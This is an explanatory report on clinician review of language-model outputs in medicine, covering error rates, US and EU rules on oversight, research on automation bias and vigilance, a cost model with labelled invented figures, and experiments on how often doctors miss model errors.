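# Human review of language model outputs in medicine and other high-stakes work: cost, strain on reviewers and selective review

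## What reviewers check, and who must answer for it

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text. Hospitals and clinics use them for writing that doctors and nurses used to do themselves. The text is fluent and usually right, but some of it is wrong in ways that could harm a patient. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a qualified person checks the output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Other fields where mistakes have serious consequences also use human review, though most of the evidence about it comes from medicine.

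The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's job, from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output as the "final filter". AHRQ adds that the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

### What the models produce, and how it goes wrong

Clinicians see model output in several forms. A model drafts replies to messages that patients send the clinic. During a visit, software called an ambient scribe records the conversation and turns it into a note for the medical record. Before a visit, a model may summarize a long record. Some systems also suggest a likely diagnosis, a test to order, or a drug and its dose.

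Reviewers must check each type of text against a different source. They compare a visit note with the conversation, which only the people in the room heard. They compare a summary with the full record, which the summary was supposed to save the doctor from reading. They check advice against both the medical literature and the patient's case.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the record or the evidence does not support. Some are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch visit notes in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the blood pressure drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient was having no fun. Others look normal. One chart summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record listed it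 as "moderate", an error that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

An omission is clinically relevant information that the output should contain but does not. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes an example collected at the University of California, Davis, in which a draft note left out the weight loss, fatigue and change of medication that the patient had talked about. Because an omission leaves nothing on the page to question, the reviewer has to start from the source and look for what is missing from the output.

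### Grading, approval and audit

People check model outputs at three points, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

Grading takes place during development, when no patient depends on the answer. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to mark errors in generated visit notes. Two doctors checked each note against a transcript of the consultation, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The developers then changed the model's instructions and had doctors grade the next batch. Over four versions of one set of instructions, major omissions fell from 61 to none.

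Approval happens in daily work, when the clinician reads the draft, edits it or leaves it alone, and signs or sends it. This is the only point at which a person can stop a particular error before it reaches the patient. The conditions are much poorer than in grading, because one person reads the draft, usually without a transcript and with other patients waiting.

An audit samples outputs already in use to estimate how often they are wrong. Taylor and colleagues ran something close to this during a two-month pilot, in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts an ambient scribe had produced for them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians likewise audited a random selection of their own notes. Self-audit makes some sense because only the clinician who was in the room knows what was said there, but it also means that a clinician who missed an error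 when signing a note is the one who looks for it again.

A figure from grading therefore shows how many errors there are to catch, but not how many a clinician catches at approval.

### How often the outputs are wrong

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 generated clinical notes, which came from 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each. They believed this was the largest manual evaluation of such notes at the time. The doctors compared the 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcripts and marked 191 (1.47%) as hallucinations. They also compared the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts with the notes and marked 1,712 (3.45%) as omitted. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major.

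The percentages look small partly because they are calculated per sentence. Across the 450 notes, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Asgari and colleagues correctly stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Checking for omissions also meant reading almost four times as many sentences as checking for hallucinations.

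These figures describe one model, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on one task, writing notes from mock primary care consultations. They also combine results from good and bad set-ups. One experiment, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best produced two and no major omissions. So the average of 1.47% is not the error rate of any product. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing prompts they were testing. Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript also made errors, with slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions.

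The figures from Davis are newer and come from real visits. The article appeared in April 2026, but the notes date from the summer of 2024. Of the 356 drafts that physicians rated for Taylor and colleagues, 18% had an omission and 11.5% a hallucination. Another 9.3% contained something that came up in the visit but that the software recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error would carry a risk of serious harm if it stayed in. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had such an error. It may not have been typical, since the physicians were volunteers who rated their own visits, and most rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for. These percentages count whole notes, so comparing the 11.5% with Asgari's 1.47% doesn't show that scribes have become worse.

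*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a study by Grolleau and colleagues (2026) of a more recent model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians checked 100 of its clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 2 and omissions in 25. Physicians who used the chart summaries with the valve error also complained more often of missing information than of invented facts. On this evidence, a reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss the more common problem, which is omission.

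Advice is harder to score because it can be wrong without contradicting the record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) to notes from African primary care. In one case the model expanded "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". In another it flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is ordinary at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A reviewer needs to know where the patient lives and how altitude affects blood oxygen to catch the second error.

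### One recommendation, three checks

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) divides checking medical advice into three steps. The reviewer checks whether the cited source exists and contains the claim, then whether the model has interpreted the source correctly, and finally whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the particular patient. An invented case shows how each step takes more work than the last.

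A 79-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. His doctor asks a model which anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) to prescribe. The output names a drug at its standard dose and cites a randomized trial in which that dose prevented more strokes and caused less bleeding than the older treatment.

The doctor first follows the citation and confirms that the trial exists and that its abstract contains both findings. This is quick because the doctor has only one document to open and one question to settle, and software can display the relevant passage. If the trial had not existed, the review could have stopped here.

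The doctor next checks whether the model described the trial fairly, which requires reading the methods and tables as well as the abstract. The investigators excluded people with severe kidney disease, and most participants were at least ten years younger than this patient. The output omits both facts. The doctor has found nothing false in it so far, and needs to know enough about such trials to look for omissions that the output doesn't signal.

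The doctor has to check the patient's chart to see whether the gap matters. Last week's blood test shows that the man's kidney function is below the trial's cut-off. His medication list includes an antifungal that raises the level of the anticoagulant in the blood, and a letter from the spring mentions a bleeding ulcer. The recommended dose could cause a serious bleed, although every statement in the output was accurate. To reject the recommendation, the doctor still has to find out what is known about patients like this one and weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding, which is most of the work of choosing the drug without a model.

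So the first check requires one page, the second a whole paper and some expertise, and the third the patient's record and any other relevant evidence, with no obvious stopping point. More citations make checking harder. Ashoo notes that a model can summarize each of several studies correctly and still combine them into a wrong conclusion. Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly, because the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

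Visit notes raise similar questions, except that reviewers check them against the conversation instead of the trial. One Davis draft attributed an anxiety medication to the patient when the person taking it was the patient's spouse. Searching the recording for the drug's name would have found it, but would not have shown who took it.

### Who answers for a missed error

In the United States the clearest rules apply to the individual doctor. State medical boards license and discipline physicians, and in April 2024 delegates from all 70 boards adopted a common policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this policy the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results. A physician who follows a model's advice should be able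 to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should document why. Doctors must also still review records that AI has generated.

The FSMB also recommends that hospitals selecting a tool train physicians to use it, show them how well it performs and review it regularly, and that developers help physicians know when to rely on it. But the boards have no power over hospitals or developers, as the FSMB acknowledges in the policy, so only the physician's duties carry a sanction. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), failure to oversee the use of AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct, with penalties from a letter of concern to loss of the licence. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a working group to revisit the subject. Its announcement, *Federation of State Medical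 Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), particularly emphasises tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician, for which there may be no reviewing physician to hold responsible.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. Subdivision (b) lifts both requirements if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The statute does not define those words, set a minimum time, require a record of the review, or limit the exemption to providers who know the patient or the specialty. A provider who skims a draft and one who checks it against the chart both appear to qualify, and in either case the patient may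 receive a message with no sign that a model wrote it. The health lawyer Carolyn Metnick advises clinics to make sure their review does not become a rubber stamp, given concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't require a second reader for medical advice. Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to certify them before sale, according to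 the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Tools that don't need this certification, which may include software that only drafts notes, could fall outside the rule.

None of this applies yet, because amendments that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also questions the duty's focus on providers, which it argues does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a clinician who knows about automation bias could still have a screen or a schedule that encourages it.

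## Why checking is hard and how its cost is calculated

Psychologists and engineers were studying people who supervise machines decades before language models existed. Most of their experiments used dials, radar screens or X-ray images, so their findings may not all apply to someone reading fluent text. Those that do apply are relevant to calculating the cost of review, because a clinic pays for a reviewer's time whether or not the reviewer finds an error.

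### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants and flight decks automated work because they thought human operators unreliable, then kept the operators on to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this takes away the practice operators need for the hardest part of the job. Their manual skills fade, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

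Bainbridge also called the checking itself "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Reviewing text is easier in some ways. A draft stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer needs, and a clinician who was in the room can judge a visit note better than the software can. But a chart summary exists because the doctor has no time to read the whole record, and advice may draw on studies that the doctor has never opened. In those cases the reviewer may again be judging only whether the text looks acceptable, and fluent text usually does. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. The error was obvious in the Dutch notes in which pantoprazole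 became "plant care", but not in the summary in which a "moderate" valve narrowing became "severe".

This loss of skill could also occur among people who review model outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". For clinicians who review text, this is still a prediction, and testing it would take years of follow-up.

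### Long sessions

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand and reported its occasional irregular jumps. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

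Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. They may also look away or think about something else. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to act at once, and they advise caution in applying laboratory results to real work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* similarly cautions that these results may not apply to office work, because many of the laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding.

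Unlike someone watching a clock, a clinician reviewing drafts reads, decides and types, often with interruptions, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly. The finding that urging people to pay attention doesn't work seems more likely to apply. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people could write down numbers without noticing what they were. A box that a clinician must tick to confirm review could fail in the same way.

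### Rare errors

There is better reason to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for targets in a series of images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

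The main explanation is that people who rarely find targets come to demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Expertise made no significant difference, so radiologists and airport screeners appear to be affected too. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

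The closest evidence for text comes from email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 messages to handle in a simulated clerical job, with cyberattacks in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", in which software that blocks most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. A more accurate language model could likewise make reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors.

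Serious errors in medical drafts are rare enough for this to matter. Physicians at Davis judged that 5.3% of drafts contained one, close to the 2% to 5% used in most of the low-prevalence experiments. But the experiments may overstate the problem for clinicians, who rarely learn whether they were right to approve a draft. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right.

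Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for this problem, including a second searcher and forced slower responses, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. A clinic could imitate these bursts by planting errors in drafts to see whether reviewers find them. But Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system.

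### Losing track of the case

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, understanding it, and being able to anticipate what comes next. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had only been monitoring and suddenly had to act would have very little of that knowledge. Later research on automation found the same difficulty, which *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes as being "out of the loop". In an example from *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), stock traders who switched from making trades to monitoring them could not keep up in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more trades.

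A doctor who is given a finished reply to a patient can approve it without opening the chart or deciding what matters, which they would have to do to write it themselves. AHRQ adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes.

This should make omissions especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to know the case to notice that something is missing. The risk is probably smaller for a visit note that the doctor approves minutes after the visit than for a summary of a patient the doctor has never met. None of the experiments described here compared the two.

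### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but sometimes wrong. When it failed to point out a problem, students with the aid were more likely to miss the problem than students who had only the instruments. Some also followed a wrong recommendation from the aid even though the instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

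The usual explanation is that people use the aid's output in place of their own search for information. But *Automation* compared people handling the same events with and without an aid, and found that those with the aid did modestly better on the events where it made no error.

Both the students' mistakes have close equivalents in human review. A clinician who accepts a hallucination has followed a wrong recommendation, and one who overlooks an omission has missed something the software did not point out. Medicine had this problem before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

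Fluent text could make automation bias worse. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, argue that a polished draft looks finished, which encourages trust and hides what is missing. Their article is a commentary with no experiment.

The conditions that encourage over-reliance are better established. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system is usually right, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. A doctor who clears a backlog of drafted replies in the evening meets all three conditions. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that automation bias can be reduced but that no method reliably removes it.

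### What it costs to catch an error

The cost of review depends on four quantities. Let c be the cost of reviewing one output, p the share of outputs with a serious error, d the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects), and H the average harm from an error that reaches a patient, expressed in money. Reviewing one output prevents harm worth p × d × H on average, so review pays when

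p × d × H > c.

The cost of each error caught is c / (p × d). The share of all outputs that contain an error the reviewer misses is p × (1 − d).

Suppose a clinic reviews 10,000 drafts, of which 2% are seriously wrong. These figures and those in the table are invented. Each review takes two minutes of a clinician's time at $150 an hour, or $5, and clinicians catch 35% of the serious errors. The clinic spends $50,000 and catches 70 of the 200 errors, at about $714 each, but misses the other 130. Review is worth its cost if the average error would do more than $714 worth of harm.

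| Invented scenario, 10,000 drafts | Total cost | Errors | Caught | Missed | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50,000 | 200 | 70 | 130 | $714 |
| Better model, 0.2% of drafts wrong | $50,000 | 20 | 7 | 13 | $7,143 |
| Better model, detection rate drops to 20% | $50,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 | $12,500 |
| One-minute skim, detection rate 15% | $25,000 | 200 | 30 | 170 | $833 |
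| Twenty-minute check, detection rate 90% | $500,000 | 200 | 180 | 20 | $2,778 |

As the model improves, each error caught costs more because reviewers read more correct drafts for every wrong one. The third row includes the rare-target effect, which raises the cost further. Patients are still safer than before, because even without review the better model would let 20 errors through, far fewer than the 130 that reviewers of the worse model miss.

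In the last two rows, the clinician reads less or more carefully. Skimming halves the cost but catches 40 fewer errors than the starting case. The twenty-minute check is closer to what the anticoagulant recommendation required, since the doctor had to read the trial and the chart. It catches 110 more errors than the two-minute review, and each additional error caught costs about $4,100. It could also take longer than doing the task without a model. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

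### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a fixed value for d, but d can fall as errors become rarer, or as the number of drafts rises and the reviewer tires. Adding 50 drafts to a doctor's evening costs more than 50 times c, because the doctor may also read the other drafts less carefully. A clinic can't safely use a detection rate from an experiment in which people reviewed a few cases without interruption.

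Using an average for harm can be more misleading. Suppose that 190 of the 200 errors in the starting case would each do $500 of harm and the other ten $100,000 each. The average is $5,475, so the formula estimates that catching 70 errors prevents about $383,000 of harm. If all 70 were minor errors, review would prevent only $35,000 of harm, less than it cost. This could happen if the least harmful errors are often the easiest to see, such as a garbled drug name that nobody would act on. The clinic needs to know how often reviewers catch the serious errors, which an overall detection rate does not show.

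Harm also varies with the type of output. Miura and colleagues rate the risk from errors as low to moderate for patient messages, moderate for visit notes, and very high for medication suggestions and orders. If a clinic used a single H for all of these, it would review messages too much and medication advice too little.

Review has benefits besides catching errors before they reach the patient. Corrections can help developers improve the system, as they did for Asgari's team. Patients may also trust a clinic more if they know a person has read what it sends them. These benefits belong on the left side of the formula, although they are hard to price.

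Review can also provide legal protection, but this mainly benefits the clinic. Where review exempts a clinic from a legal duty, as it does with California's AI disclaimer requirement, the clinic could have a good financial reason to pay for review that catches almost no errors and would do almost nothing for patients.

The formula also omits some drawbacks of review. Reviewers sometimes change correct text, and reviewing drafts takes time away from other patients.

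### The case for reviewing everything

The best argument for universal review is that nobody knows beforehand which drafts are wrong. A clinic that skips a draft catches none of its errors, so even a poor reviewer is an improvement. In the starting case, review pays for itself once the average harm exceeds $714. An avoidable hospital admission would cost many times that.

Error rates can also change without warning. Miura and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently after a vendor's update, so clinics should assume that its performance will drift. A clinician who reads every draft has some chance of noticing a new kind of error in the first week. Miura and colleagues want a person to review every message before it goes to a patient and document that review, and an authorized prescriber to review any change in medication.

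Accountability is another reason to keep human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, and under US medical boards' policy, the physician is responsible for any harm. It is hard to justify holding doctors responsible for messages they never saw. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept such systems without them.

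The arguments for reviewing every draft are strongest for medication changes and orders, where one missed error can do great harm. They are weaker for large volumes of routine text, because universal review creates the conditions in which people stop noticing errors. A clinic could also detect a change after an update by auditing a random sample, which would require reading far fewer drafts. In the starting case, clinicians spend 333 hours reviewing every draft and still miss 130 of the 200 errors. If a clinic could identify the riskier drafts in advance, it could spend those hours on longer checks of fewer drafts.

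## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

To judge how well its review works, a clinic needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. Everyday records rarely contain this figure, because a missed error usually looks the same as a correct statement. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians outputs that the researchers know to be wrong and counting how many errors the clinicians miss. In the two experiments that counted errors this way, clinicians missed most of them. Doctors did better in some experiments on diagnosis, where they had to give their own answer.

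### Errors that clinicians let through

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area a simulated inbox. Each physician read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics lists in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

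PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the errors in four wrong drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them (65%), and only one physician corrected all four. According to Medical Economics, between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts unedited, so at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each wrong draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of careful review would count those messages as checked.

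Only five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis. The signs were in the patient's message, so physicians didn't need a chart or a journal to find the problem, but they had to think about the child's symptoms before accepting the draft's explanation. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, so they missed the others, including the typo, nearly as often. Four errors are too few to rank one kind against another, though the result is consistent with omissions being especially hard to catch.

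After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. A clinic therefore can't learn whether its review works by asking the reviewers. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, although 18 messages is a short session compared with a working day. The experiment could not test the idea because every physician saw the same proportion of errors.

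The experiment also had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some of the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too, so the result measures how often review failed but not how many of those failures the drafts caused. The sample was 20 physicians from one hospital system, so each physician accounts for five percentage points of each rate.

The lowest detection rate comes from an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. Junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in simulated encounters. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

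Ashoo's account leaves out how many clinicians took part, how many hallucinations each saw, and what counted as detecting one. Without these details, we can't tell whether the 13% who found nothing were careless reviewers, whom a clinic might identify and retrain, or were unlucky. If every clinician had a 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination and saw a dozen, about 13% would miss them all by chance.

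The result on stakes is the more useful one, if it holds up. Reviewers who gave more attention to riskier statements would catch a larger share of serious errors than of minor ones, so even a low overall detection rate would prevent much of the harm. These clinicians apparently did not do so. A lower detection rate also raises the cost of each error caught. In the invented clinic that paid $714 per error caught, a rate of 15.8% instead of 35% would raise that cost to about $1,580.

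### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Physicians who ask a model for a diagnosis still have to give their own, so researchers can measure whether wrong advice changes it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They first described the trial in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

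All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes (short written descriptions of invented patients) and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

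Reports of the trial give two different pairs of scores because they cite different outcomes. The primary outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. In the preprint, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. The secondary outcome was the accuracy of the physician's top diagnosis, which the preprint reports as 90.5% and 76.1%. Ashoo, citing the published version, gives 90% and 76% for this secondary outcome.

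The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the reasoning score. For each case, physicians earn points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for findings that support or count against those diagnoses, for their final choice and for up to three sensible next steps. A physician who chooses the wrong final diagnosis can still earn the other points, which may be why planted errors reduced the reasoning score less than they reduced the accuracy of the final diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, the reasoning score was 14.0 percentage points lower with planted errors, and final-diagnosis accuracy was 18.3 points lower. Both differences were well above the 8 points that the researchers had designed the trial to detect, although they recruited 22 physicians per group instead of the planned 25.

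Both outcomes average the three cases with planted errors and the three without, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Neither measures how often physicians detected the errors. If physicians in the second group named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of the cases without planted errors, as the control group did, they must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with them to average 76.1% overall. On that assumption, a wrong recommendation lowered their accuracy by about 29 percentage points.

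NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other physicians were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it would be about 41 points, and about half of their answers would still have been right. This is a rough estimate from group averages, but it is easier to compare with other experiments than the published scores are.

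Participants in the trial showed automation bias despite 20 hours of training. Because every group was trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the bias. Ashoo's claim that training made no difference therefore goes further than the design allows. The same group has since run a randomized trial of a different remedy, behavioural nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without restricting them (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

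The trial also had no group working without a model. Physicians in the control group had good advice on all six cases and may have done better than they would have alone, so part of the gap could reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists rejected most wrong advice in two of the three formats tested. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A comparison group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in this output were GPT-4's own, and the researchers planted none.

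When the model gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of assessments, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. When the model gave step-by-step reasoning, they did so in 30%. When it gave a ranked list, they matched its wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. Doctors commonly work through a list of possible diagnoses, so the model's list may have looked like the result of that work, but Spitzer and colleagues did not test why it had this effect.

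These rates are based on few errors. The model was wrong in five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, in four when it gave its reasoning, and in seven when it gave a list. The researchers also counted any answer that differed from the model's as an override, so a radiologist who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another was counted as a success.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. However, they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Part of the gain probably came from the model's higher accuracy, since it was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When all three formats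 were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format.

Explanations can do harm when the reader knows less. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly help. Orson Xu's team at Columbia University had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, use a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively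 Misinformed Patient*.

A physician who agrees with a model's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had deliberately difficult conditions. Throughout each consultation, a tool based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor saw the suggestions in only about half of the consultations.

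When the tool was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The same symptoms apparently misled both the doctors and the model. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the tool's influence than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the tool had any influence. Similarly, some of the radiologists who "followed" GPT-4's wrong diagnoses would probably have made the same mistakes alone.

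The tool also improved diagnosis. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. Consultations took 10.7% longer. Two features of the study favour the tool. The tool's manufacturer, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations, and the doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic.

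### When the evidence contradicts a label

A reviewer might miss individual errors but still learn, over many patients, that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026). The "AI" was a label they attached to fictitious patients, not a language model or any other working AI.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined that they were treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. Each patient had a label, attributed to an AI, indicating either high or only slight sensitivity to the drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the label.

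The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. They gave 51 for the others, which was almost exactly right, but 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive, wrongly believing that the drug worked better for them.

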